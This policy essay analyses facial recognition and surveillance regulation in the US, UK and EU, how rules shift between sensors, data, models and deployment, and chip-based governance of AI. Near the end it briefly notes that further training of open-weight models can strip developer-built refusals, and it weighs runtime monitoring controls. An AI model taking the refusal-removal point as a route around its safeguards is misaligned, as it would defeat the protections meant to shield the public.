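Virginia reversed its policy more completely than most. Its 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature passed a statute authorising it. The 2022 law that replaced it allows police to use the software for a list of purposes. They may not use it to follow a person through public places in real time or cite a match in a warrant application, but a defendant can use a match as evidence of innocence. Police therefore no longer need a new law to use facial recognition for the listed purposes, and critics would need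 one to stop them. Police still face some limits that did not exist before 2021.

Interest has revived a little since then. In September 2026, a committee of Maui's county council voted 7–1 for a bill on licence plate readers but deferred one on facial recognition, which the county's police did not yet use, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026).

### Milwaukee's directive

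Milwaukee now bars its police from using facial recognition, but no legislature passed the rule. The police had used other agencies' software for years and wanted permanent access of their own. They wanted to get this by accepting an offer from a company called Biometrica, which would give them $24,000 worth of licences in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs.

*Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes the meeting that ended the plan. More than 60 residents attended the city's Fire and Police Commission on 5 February, and many testified against the technology. Commissioners then learned that the police had kept using it while still drafting a policy on it. The next day the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned its use and stopped trying to acquire it. His chief of staff said the department still believed the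 technology was useful but valued public trust more. The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed".

The commission had little power to impose a ban because the state legislature had removed its authority over police policy. The rule is therefore a directive from the chief, which he or a successor could withdraw in a day. It lasts only until the department finishes its policy.

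The ACLU of Wisconsin's attempts to find out how police had used the software show how hard such use is to oversee. The group waited five months for records and threatened to sue before the department answered that it did not track requests for searches in individual investigations. The ACLU then asked about 16 cases that the police had chosen to present as successes, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention facial recognition. The department began logging its searches only in 2024. Searches from before then still matter in court because cases that involved them are still open, according to Blake (2026) in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*.

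### Shops and arenas

Most city bans on facial recognition apply only to the city government. When San Francisco passed its ordinance, MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out that private companies could still use the technology. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020. City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities* changed the city code to bar businesses from using face recognition in shops, restaurants and other places open to the public, unless they need it to comply with another law. A person whose face a business scans unlawfully can sue for at least $1,000 for each day of the violation. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, and Oregon's bankers asked for an exception so that they could give police evidence about robberies.

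New York City has so far required much less. Since 2021, businesses that collect customers' biometric data have had to post a sign at the entrance, and they may not sell the data. A pending bill would ban businesses open to the public from using biometric recognition to identify customers. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York campaign group, renewed its call for such a ban when it welcomed the council's ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices.

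The bill became popular because of a case in which face recognition identified people correctly. In 2022 the company that owns Madison Square Garden used the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company, including a mother accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show. Retailers have a stronger reason to want the technology, since a small number of people commit much of the shoplifting in many shops. New York could let shops use it against shoplifters and forbid its use to exclude lawyers, but would then need someone to inspect each shop's watchlist.

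### Europe's default ban

The EU's AI Act forbids police to use live identification in places open to the public, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

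An exception applies only if the member state has passed a law allowing it. Police then need permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds them, and they must limit the time, the area and the people they look for. In an emergency they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

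This ban has applied since February 2025. Live identification stays unlawful unless a government acts to permit it, which favours opponents of the technology. If the ban applied in London, it would rule out most of the Met's current use of live facial recognition, because the Met's watchlists hold at least 17,000 images and police could hardly show that they strictly needed to look for each of those people at a particular junction.

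Searches of recorded pictures face looser limits. Police will need approval within 48 hours of such a search unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from evidence tied directly to the crime, which is what detectives mostly want the software for. These rules are among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed those duties for biometric systems to 2 December 2027.

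Hungary shows why the distinction between live and later identification matters. In March 2025 its parliament banned events like the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was punishable only by a fine, so it was not among the serious crimes for which the EU AI Act lets police use live identification. But police who film a march and search the footage the following week can argue that they did not use live identification, even though the marchers lose their anonymity either way. The strict necessity test in EU data protection law still applies, and that law is the main protection until the AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems take effect.

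### Bridges and the British vans

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition, and its courts have set the main limits. South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed its cameras had scanned him twice, once while shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. He challenged the force in court with the help of the campaign group Liberty, lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

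The Court of Appeal found three faults. The force's policy left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". This also made the force's assessment of the data protection risks inadequate. Finally, the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty to check.

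Bridges lost on another point that matters more to opponents of scanning. He argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The court held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not become weighty because many people shared it. The opposing view is that scanning a crowd changes a public place even if no one in it can point to an injury. If the court is right, a police force could scan millions of people without the proportionality test becoming harder to pass.

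The judgment specified what a lawful police policy had to contain, and forces wrote one. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, and a challenge to the Met's policy by Shaun Thompson and Big Brother Watch failed in April 2026. Police use of live recognition grew in the meantime. South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, whereas the Met alone scanned more than three million in the year to September 2025. Such a rule can make police more careful about each deployment, but it doesn't limit the number of deployments.

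In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked how serious a crime should be to justify their use and proposed a regulator to oversee them. In a January 2026 white paper, before any such law was in place, ministers promised to increase the number of recognition vans in England and Wales from ten to 50. Expanding before legislating may affect what Parliament can pass, because each new van gives police forces something to lose from a strict law.

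English councils also use facial recognition, and they called for more regulation in September 2026 as their use grew (Peters, 2026, *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*). Users rarely ask for rules on themselves, but officials who have to decide alone whether a scheme is lawful may prefer a clear rule to the risk of a lawsuit. A statute that covered only the police would not give councils that rule.

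### Wrongful arrests

By May 2024, facial recognition had led American police to arrest at least seven innocent people, six of them Black, according to the Washington Post's count. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests in 2026, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Investigators had run facial recognition on a blurred still from the shop's video, and the results included his driver's licence photograph. They put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

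The line-up did not independently confirm the match, though it appeared to. An investigative search returns lookalikes even if the culprit is not in the gallery, and police then place one of them beside five or so people whom the software did not select. A witness who compares them with a memory or a video will tend to choose the lookalike, so the line-up repeats the search's mistake.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police now need independent evidence to arrest someone identified by a match, or by a line-up that follows directly from a match. This is the kind of rule on use that the science advisers wanted, since it governs the decision that causes the harm. It would have prevented Williams's arrest whatever software the police had used. It does not address searches made for trivial reasons that produce a correct match, and defence lawyers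 can enforce it only if they know that police ran a search.

Defendants often do not know that police used facial recognition to identify them. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, used it to identify a man accused of selling $50 of cocaine and left this out of their report. Prosecutors in many places have no duty to tell defendants. The seven known cases are therefore a minimum. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them, because the number of searches American police have run is unknown. Supporters can say that a handful of cases in many years is a small harm, but police forces have not kept the records that would support or refute this.

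### Whether it reduces violent crime

The strongest evidence for police use comes from a 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. They followed 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, recorded when each city's police adopted facial recognition, and compared the changes in violence. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

effect = change in cities that adopted − change over the same period in cities that did not.

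Suppose the homicide rate falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people in cities that adopted facial recognition and from 10 to 9 elsewhere (invented figures). The estimated effect of the technology is a fall of one, because the rate would presumably have fallen by one without it. Johnson and colleagues found that adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, especially in cities that adopted early. They found no sign that it widened racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in 2022, did associate adoption with wider racial gaps in arrests.

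The method controls for nationwide trends and permanent differences between cities, but not for other changes in the same cities at about the same time. A department that buys facial recognition may also be hiring analysts, installing cameras and building a centre to monitor them, and the software's estimated effect would include part of the effect of those changes.

The small number of searches is another reason for caution. Minneapolis police ran about 47 searches a year in a city with several thousand violent crimes a year. Even if every search had solved a different violent crime, which is far too generous an assumption, the searches would have solved about one in a hundred. New Orleans police used facial recognition 13 times in the nine months from October 2022 and recorded no arrests from those uses. So few searches could cut homicide noticeably only if they caught a few people who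 would otherwise have killed again, or if criminals believed that police used the software much more than they did.

The case for live facial recognition in London is more direct, because the Metropolitan Police can name the people its officers arrested after an alert, some of whom were wanted for serious violence. Arrest figures alone do not show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or whether the streets became safer.

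The American findings are about homicide and serious violence, so they don't support allowing searches over a $50 drug sale. A city could permit searches only for a short list of serious crimes, as the EU does for live identification, and keep most of the benefit that Johnson and colleagues report. Police would then have to record the suspected crime before each search, which would also give auditors the log that Milwaukee lacked.

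## Why rules and the practices they target move between layers

After San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, officers asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Seven years later, American councils were voting on street cameras, and many left recognition software alone. Both are examples of migration, the movement of a practice or rule from one layer to another. Police forces and companies move to layers that a rule leaves open, while lawmakers move to layers they have the power and votes to regulate.

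People can keep a practice going by switching to another signal, handing the work to another organisation, or doing it later or on a different machine. Even when such a change follows a rule, it is hard to show that the rule caused it, because police and vendors have other reasons to adopt new tools.

### Searching video by clothing

Veritone's Track had 400 customers in 2025, including police departments and universities. An investigator chooses a body size, gender, hairstyle, garment or accessory, and the software searches recorded video for people who match and arranges the sightings in a timeline. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents' doorbell cameras. Federal prosecutors began using Track in August 2024. Track did not yet work on live video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said it would in less than a year.

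Steelberg told MIT Technology Review that Track was meant to help find suspects "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Veritone tells buyers that the software keeps them compliant with privacy laws. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) concludes that some police have turned to Track because at least a dozen states limit facial recognition.

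Track's 400 customers are not evidence of that. A trade group's 2024 count found bans in only 21 cities or counties. Even if the police in all of them had bought Track, they would make up about 5% of its customers. State laws that restrict the technology without banning it could account for more. It is unclear whether anyone uses Track in a place where facial recognition is banned.

The technology is also older than the bans. Veritone built Track with software from a spin-off it bought in 2022, according to Queen Mary University of London. A professor there founded the company in 2007, 12 years before the first American ban, to track people and vehicles in public places. New Orleans used a similar product, BriefCam, for years and says it stopped in late 2019, when the city had no ban on facial recognition.

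Such software is useful to police because it works when a suspect's face is hidden or too far from the camera, and it can follow cars. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, promoted it in StateScoop (2024) as help with property crime, of which police solve less than 10% by many estimates. Veritone would probably have sold Track to many of the same customers even if no city had banned facial recognition.

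A researcher could estimate how much the bans affect police use of software that searches video by clothing, using the method that Johnson and colleagues applied to violent crime. If use of the software rose from 5% to 30% of police forces in cities with a ban, and from 5% to 20% in similar cities without one (invented figures), the bans would explain about 10 points of the 25-point rise. Most of the bans are older than Track, so data from before the bans would have to come from products like BriefCam. The estimate would be rough, because the group with bans would have about 20 cities and a single purchase would move its share by five points, but it would be better evidence than a customer count or a sales pitch.

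Track can do some of what the bans were meant to prevent. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, gives the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Software that recognises the outfit can follow that person from day to day about as well as facial recognition can. Searching by clothing also works on video in which no face is visible, so police may look through recordings they would once have ignored.

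### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi equipment can act as a sensor because radio signals bounce off people as well as walls. Since the Wi-Fi 5 standard, routers have been able to aim their signal at a particular device. To do this, a router needs regular reports on how the signal is arriving, which the device sends unencrypted. Anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record these reports without the network's password. A person walking through the room changes the reports in a pattern that seems to depend on how that person walks.

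Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, tested whether those reports are enough to recognise someone. They recruited 197 people from a student panel at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, and each walked through a test area 40 times at a normal pace. Four receivers, one of them in the next room, recorded the walks. The participants also walked quickly, through a turnstile, with a backpack and with a crate of bottles. The recordings of 161 people were usable. The researchers trained a simple model on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest.

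The model identified the right person in 99.5% of about 1,260 test walks, compared with less than 1% for guessing. It also did well on the other walking styles, which were not in its training data. To check whether it had merely learned something about the room on a given day, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room made between participants. It matched these to the participant recorded before or after only about 2% of the time, so it was evidently responding to the people.

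The result is much weaker as evidence that Wi-Fi could identify a stranger in the street. When the researchers trained the model on the best receiver and tested it on the other three, accuracy fell below 5%, so someone who moved the router or the laptop might have to train it again. The participants wore no skirts, baggy clothes or heels, and it is unclear whether the model would still recognize them months later. The model could choose only among the 161 people it was trained on, so it would have identified a stranger as one of them. Research on Wi-Fi identification in general finds that it performs worse when the surroundings change or several people are present, according to *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025).

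An operator would also need to record each person once while knowing who it was. Todt and colleagues suggest that a café's network could do this by recognising a regular customer from her phone. It could then recognise her by her walk on a day when she leaves the phone at home to go to a protest.

There is no public evidence that any police force uses Wi-Fi to identify people, so it is a possible substitute for cameras rather than one that a rule has already produced. Many rules would miss it. San Francisco's ban covers faces, and Illinois's biometric act does not list the way a person walks. A rule requiring a council to approve every new camera would not apply to Wi-Fi routers that are already installed. European law is broader, and the researchers told their participants that they were collecting biometric data under the GDPR. Todt and colleagues would rather fix the equipment, for example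 by encrypting the reports, but this would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might make some devices incompatible.

### New Orleans and Project NOLA

In New Orleans the work moved to an organisation that the city's rule did not bind. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It puts cameras on homes, bars, churches and shops whose owners volunteer and pay a fee, and collects the video in an office on the University of New Orleans campus. It had around 1,500 cameras in 2015, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

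New Orleans' ban began with a November 2020 report in The Lens, a local news site, that the police had been using facial recognition through the FBI and the state police despite having denied it for years. The police superintendent said he had not known about it. A month later, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*, the council voted 6–1 to ban city use of the technology. The ordinance also banned software that tracks people by clothing, size or other traits, so it did not leave the gap that Track later filled elsewhere.

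The ordinance forbade officials to "access" facial recognition or use information derived from it, but it let them use evidence from the software if the city had neither requested it nor known about it. The ordinance bound only the city government, so it did not restrict what Project NOLA could install.

The New Orleans council voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let police use facial recognition again, according to Myers, *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. Murders had been at their lowest for decades when the council passed the ban, but the city had 145 in the first half of 2022. Detectives could now ask a state police data centre to compare a picture of a suspect with mugshots and other images, but only for listed violent crimes and after trying other methods. When a council member asked how often police had used the technology before the ban, and with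 what result, the sergeant presenting the policy had no figures. The council kept the ban on tracking by clothing. In August it required quarterly reports on the searches, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

In the same year, Project NOLA added live facial recognition to its newest cameras. By 2025 about 200 of its 5,000 cameras had it, most of them in and around the French Quarter. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* reported that the system was searching for about 250 people on "hot lists". Some were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had added others himself because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produced hundreds of matches. Police officers received alerts through an app, but no supervisor approved them and the council received no reports, according to Biometric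 Update. The live alerts broke the 2022 rule, which allowed only searches with a still picture after a crime.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, concluded in April 2025 that the alerts were probably unlawful and suspended them. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the suspension covered the French Quarter's police district at first and the whole city a few weeks later. In May the Washington Post revealed that police had received the alerts for two years and that the system had played a part in dozens of arrests, though the people arrested had not been told.

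Supporters soon had a strong example. On 16 May ten inmates escaped from the city jail, and the cameras found two of them in the French Quarter within minutes, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission. Kirkpatrick has credited the technology with identifying one. "This system works," Lagarde said, adding that a pause could lead to deaths. Kirkpatrick asked the council to allow live alerts.

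Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have let police use facial recognition to find wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. In *Project Dystopia*, written for EPIC, Agaro (2025) argued that the council should restore the 2020 ban because police had broken a modest limit. After several postponements, one of the sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal in August. His mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed more study and mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

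Kirkpatrick would have preferred a city-owned system. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR. That plan also stalled, because opponents feared that the state or federal government would take over the system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, who opposes live recognition, concluded that the city had "defaulted to a private model".

Emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained from the police show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months after the suspension. Lagarde told one detective that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed a complaint from Wollenweber on the ground that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who published this account for the ACLU in April 2026, presumes that the practice was still going on then. The police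 have released no later emails, so the presumption is reasonable but unproved. Project NOLA also says that it sends the police "unsolicited" tips.

The department's reading of "use" would defeat almost any limit on police searches, because an officer who emails a photograph and gets back a location has the same result as one who runs the software. The 2020 ordinance uses the word "access", which leaves much less room for that argument.

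Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" with the police's legal duties. Lagarde replies that his system is more accountable than a government's because volunteers host the cameras and can unplug them, and says he asks for a case number with every police request. The volunteers can withdraw, but most of the people scanned on Bourbon Street are visitors and neighbours who never agreed to host a camera.

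Project NOLA's private network had been growing for a decade before the ban, so the ban did not create it. Lagarde says he added recognition because his staff had too much video to watch. New Orleans police had also relied on outside agencies for facial recognition before any rule prohibited it. The evidence that officers were evading the rule comes from emails sent after the suspension, when the superintendent had already said publicly that the alerts might be unlawful.

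Evidence of this kind is rare because few police departments keep records of their use of facial recognition (Fortune, 2025). Most known cases of police getting round a rule came to light through journalists and public records requests, so nobody can tell how common the practice is.

### Searching later, or on another device

Maine and Montana do not let police use facial recognition on live video, and the EU's AI Act also limits live use more tightly than later searches. Police under such a rule can record first and search afterwards.

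The delay matters when officers want to stop someone on the spot, but it matters little when they want to know where someone has been. Project NOLA says it keeps video for 30 days, and its operators can enter a face and retrieve every recording in which the person appears. One New Orleans officer asked for pictures of a suspect from before a robbery, when he was wearing a particular bag. A search of the stored video can reconstruct a month of someone's movements, while a live alert gives police one location at one moment. A rule that limits only live identification therefore does not cover what may be the more revealing use.

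The software can also move from a central server to the device that takes the picture, as it did with Project NOLA's newer cameras. This can help or harm privacy, depending on who owns the device. A phone that unlocks by face stores its owner's template, whereas Meta's NameTag code would have stored other people's templates on the phone of the person wearing the glasses.

An Illinois court ruled that Apple did not possess the biometric templates on its customers' phones. If courts extended that ruling to smart glasses, a company could avoid the state's biometric act by keeping strangers' templates on the wearer's device. No court has decided whether the ruling extends that far, and a judge could treat the cases differently because the phone's owner chose to enrol and the stranger did not.

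### Why lawmakers change layers

Lawmakers can act only where they have legal authority. A city council decides what its departments buy and do, but it cannot tell a software company in another state what to train. This is why most city bans restrict the city's own staff. It also explains some of what New Orleans did in 2026. In August the council required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In September the city turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, which *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) describes.

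But a council's legal authority still leaves it several options. Portland barred businesses from using facial recognition, so a city can sometimes regulate private operators. New Orleans police had allowed Project NOLA to put cameras on city property, and the city could presumably withdraw that permission. Authority also changes slowly. San Francisco had much the same powers in 2026 as in 2019, so its powers cannot explain why attention in American cities shifted from software to cameras in between.

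A second explanation is that people object to what they can see. In NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF says that people who learn to recognise Flock's licence plate readers start to notice how many there are. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week and holds a sign on a long pole in front of a camera, a kind of protest that isn't possible with a database.

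Crime centre software lets police search camera feeds, plate records and other data in one place. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, considers such systems a much greater threat to privacy than plate readers alone, yet they have drawn almost no large public protest. A good explanation is that they are less visible than plate readers.

A visible camera probably becomes a political problem only after somebody has explained what it does. Plate readers stood beside American roads for years before the cancellations began, and Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada sell similar readers but have largely escaped the anger. In New Orleans, most people on Bourbon Street seemed unaware that the cameras overhead could recognise them. Activists now explain the readers with online maps, and a group in Washington, D.C., held a public meeting in a library to show residents where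 the city's readers are.

The number of companies may also matter. A campaign is easier to run against one well-known brand than against dozens of face recognition developers, and people had come to associate plate readers with Flock. But a city can leave the company and keep the technology, as Denver and Longmont, Colorado, did when they signed with Flock's competitors in 2026. Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch to his company, although Axon would not say how much business it had gained. Having few firms to target seems to help campaigns win votes but do little to make the results last.

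Repeals of facial recognition bans are usually attributed to crime and lobbying, as in Reuters (2022), which cited a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. The timing in New Orleans closely fits the crime explanation. Homicide reports there had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent told reporters that technology was needed to solve these crimes. The influence of developer lobbying is harder to see there, since the public pressure came from the mayor, the police, and civic and business groups.

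Violence rose in much of the United States in those years, though, and most cities with bans kept them. Rising crime evidently gives opponents of a limit an opportunity, but they still need a council majority. It is an even weaker predictor of which layer lawmakers will choose. The first version of the 2022 proposal in New Orleans would also have allowed tracking by clothing and predictive policing, but the sponsor dropped both before the vote, even though the murder rate was as strong an argument for those tools as for facial recognition.

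Crime alone does not explain the events of 2026 either. The cancellations accelerated even after Providence police used Flock's readers to trace the suspect in a shooting that killed two students at Brown University, finding him in less than a week, according to Fortune (2026).

Scandals best explain when rules change. New York passed its 1903 statute in the first legislative session after Abigail Roberson lost her case over the flour advertisement. New Orleans banned facial recognition a month after The Lens exposed its use. In August 2026, as cancellations of Flock contracts surged, Florida authorities arrested a police officer accused of searching the company's data more than 700 times for his estranged wife's car. Scandals can also influence which layer gets regulated, because legislators tend to restrict whatever appeared in the news story, such as the advertisement in New York, the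 police department's software in New Orleans, and the plate reader in 2026.

This evidence has a weakness, because anyone who starts with a list of rules and looks for a scandal before each one will usually find something, but will miss the scandals that led to no rule. Meta removed the NameTag code within a day of WIRED's report, and no American law against the feature followed. The Washington Post's story about New Orleans was as damaging as the one in The Lens, but the first ordinance to follow it would have legalized the practice. A scandal forces officials to respond, and crime and politics at the time seem to influence whether they tighten or loosen the rule.

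### Whether the movement has a direction

The dates do not support the view that regulation moved steadily from devices to software as cameras became common and computers became able to interpret their pictures.

| Year | Who acted | What the rule does | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | New York legislature | Requires consent to use a person's picture in advertising | Deployment |
| 1973 | Sweden | Requires permission to keep computerised records | Data |
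| 2007 | New Hampshire legislature | Bans plate scanners, with a few exceptions | Sensors |
| 2008 | Illinois legislature | Requires consent before companies collect fingerprints or face templates | Data |
| 2016 | New Hampshire legislature | Allows police plate readers but limits most records to three minutes | Data |
| 2019 | San Francisco supervisors | Bans city use of facial recognition | Deployment |
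| 2021 | US Federal Trade Commission | Orders Everalbum to delete photographs and models | Data and model |
| 2022 | Virginia legislature | Lets police use accurate software for listed purposes | Model and deployment |
| 2025 | European Union | Bans untargeted face scraping and most live police identification | Data and deployment |
| 2026 | American cities and states | End contracts for plate readers or ban them on state roads | Sensors |
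| 2026 | New York courts | Ban smart glasses from court buildings | Sensors |

The table shows sensor rules in 2007 and 2026 and data rules throughout. These are well-known cases, and a full count might look different, but it would also include the beach resorts that banned Kodaks and Sweden's decades of camera permits. Sweden abolished the last of those permits in 2025, just before American cities began cancelling plate reader contracts in large numbers, so the two countries were moving in opposite directions on cameras.

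Rules on models come late because legislators can regulate a capability at the model layer only after the model has become good enough to matter. In 2001 Tampa's facial recognition software could not recognise anybody, so there was little reason to require a test of its accuracy or the deletion of a model.

New rules have also mostly been added to old ones. New York's 1903 statute, Illinois's biometric act and San Francisco's ban were all in force when the plate reader cancellations began. Virginia and New Orleans replaced their bans, and California let its moratorium expire, but none of them did so in order to regulate cameras instead. The attention of legislators and campaigners has moved between layers more than the rules have. Rules are easier to evade when nobody is watching them, as the emails in New Orleans suggest.

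The renewed focus on cameras in 2026 may have missed crime centre software. Anderson (2026), in *Flock is catching flak*, reports that this software greatly extends what police can see by combining large amounts of data, and that the public often overlooks it. A city that removes its Flock readers but keeps the software can still connect it to other cameras, including private ones.

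## Whether the comparison holds for AI that needs no sensors

Crime centre software is of little use without cameras, so a city can limit it by refusing to connect more of them. Other kinds of AI can be misused without installing anything near the victim, so a city cannot limit them this way. A criminal who asks a model for malicious code needs only a computer and a target on the internet. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs a photograph, which the classmate has probably already posted.

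These systems still have data, a model and a deployment, but they lack sensors, which regulators could count, inspect and unplug. The usual proposal is to regulate computing hardware instead, because developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips.

### Chips in place of cameras

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments struggle to control data, algorithms and trained models because anyone can copy and share them. Chips are physical objects, and the paper attributes four properties to the computing power, or "compute", that they provide.

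- Compute is detectable, because training a large model often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer far more easily than it can keep a file from someone.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can measure, report and check the amount.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

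The amount of compute used in training is

training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each × seconds of training.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A chip that completes 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would take about 317 years to reach that total. Finishing in 30 days would take almost 3,900 of these chips, which would be hard to hide.

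Cameras do less well on the same four properties.

| Property | Chips for training large models | Fixed street cameras | Phones and camera glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Mostly, since large clusters need space and power | Partly, though San Diego's police overlooked the cameras in the city's streetlights | Poorly, since bystanders often do not notice them |
| Excludable | Yes, a government can block a sale | Only on public land or where public money pays | Hardly, once millions of people own one |
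| Quantifiable | Yes, in operations | Yes, but the number reveals little about the software | Roughly, from sales |
| Concentrated supply | Yes, at several steps | Partly, with few plate reader brands but many sellers of ordinary cameras | Partly, with few makers of camera glasses but many of hidden cameras |

Counting chips can mislead, as counting cameras can. San Diego's second camera network was smaller than its first but more capable. AI developers likewise get more from each operation as algorithms improve, and they also keep using more operations. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the current record would be passed in about 20 months.

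Portable cameras once had a concentrated supply too. While Eastman's factory was developing the film from the first Kodaks, a government could have regulated their owners through that factory. That option disappeared as cameras became cheap and common. Compute may also become harder to regulate if chips spread and small models become more capable.

### What the hardware can do so far

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed hardware controls by how close they are to working. Some rely on existing records, such as cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model, and researchers have reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users.

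That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others (invented figures). It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only 16% of its flags would be right. Police face the same problem when they search a crowd for a few wanted people. Nobody has systematically tested how the software performs when a customer disguises the work.

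Metering on the chip itself would be harder to fool. In one design, each chip carries thousands of small security blocks that count down a permitted amount of computing and stop the chip when it runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. But no working prototype exists. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take four more years before enough chips in use had the meter. A project that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

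Ansari finds that the controls an international treaty would need most are the least developed, and that the concentration of chip manufacturing may not last until those controls are ready. EU regulators rely on developers to report their own compute figures. The United States had a reporting rule for training above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Export controls are the strictest hardware rules in force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But on their own, the controls do not let officials check where a chip goes after its sale, nor do they stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power in the cloud.

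### After training ends

A training threshold does not cover what people do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model's capability can grow after training if a developer lets it reason for longer, lets it try a problem many times, or connects it to tools and memory. As a result, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

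The alternative is to govern models while they run, for example by checking customers' identities, monitoring requests or reading a model's written reasoning. Ansari rated 20 such controls and found that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a skilled state that runs the model itself. Monitoring every request would also intrude on users far more than inspecting a few training runs.

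Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken both approaches. The user supplies the hardware, so there may be no provider to monitor requests, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer built in. Efficient models make regulation harder still. *Beyond Training* cites a researcher named Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. *AI #173*, a 2026 newsletter, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 cost four cents per task on an independent test, though it scored well behind the leading closed models.

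This objection is strong for capabilities that open models already have, but weaker for the most capable models, which still need large clusters and stay under their developers' control, at least at first. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated and warn that specialised models can be dangerous without much compute. A chip rule would miss facial recognition, for example, because capable face models are free to download.

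### Regulating uses

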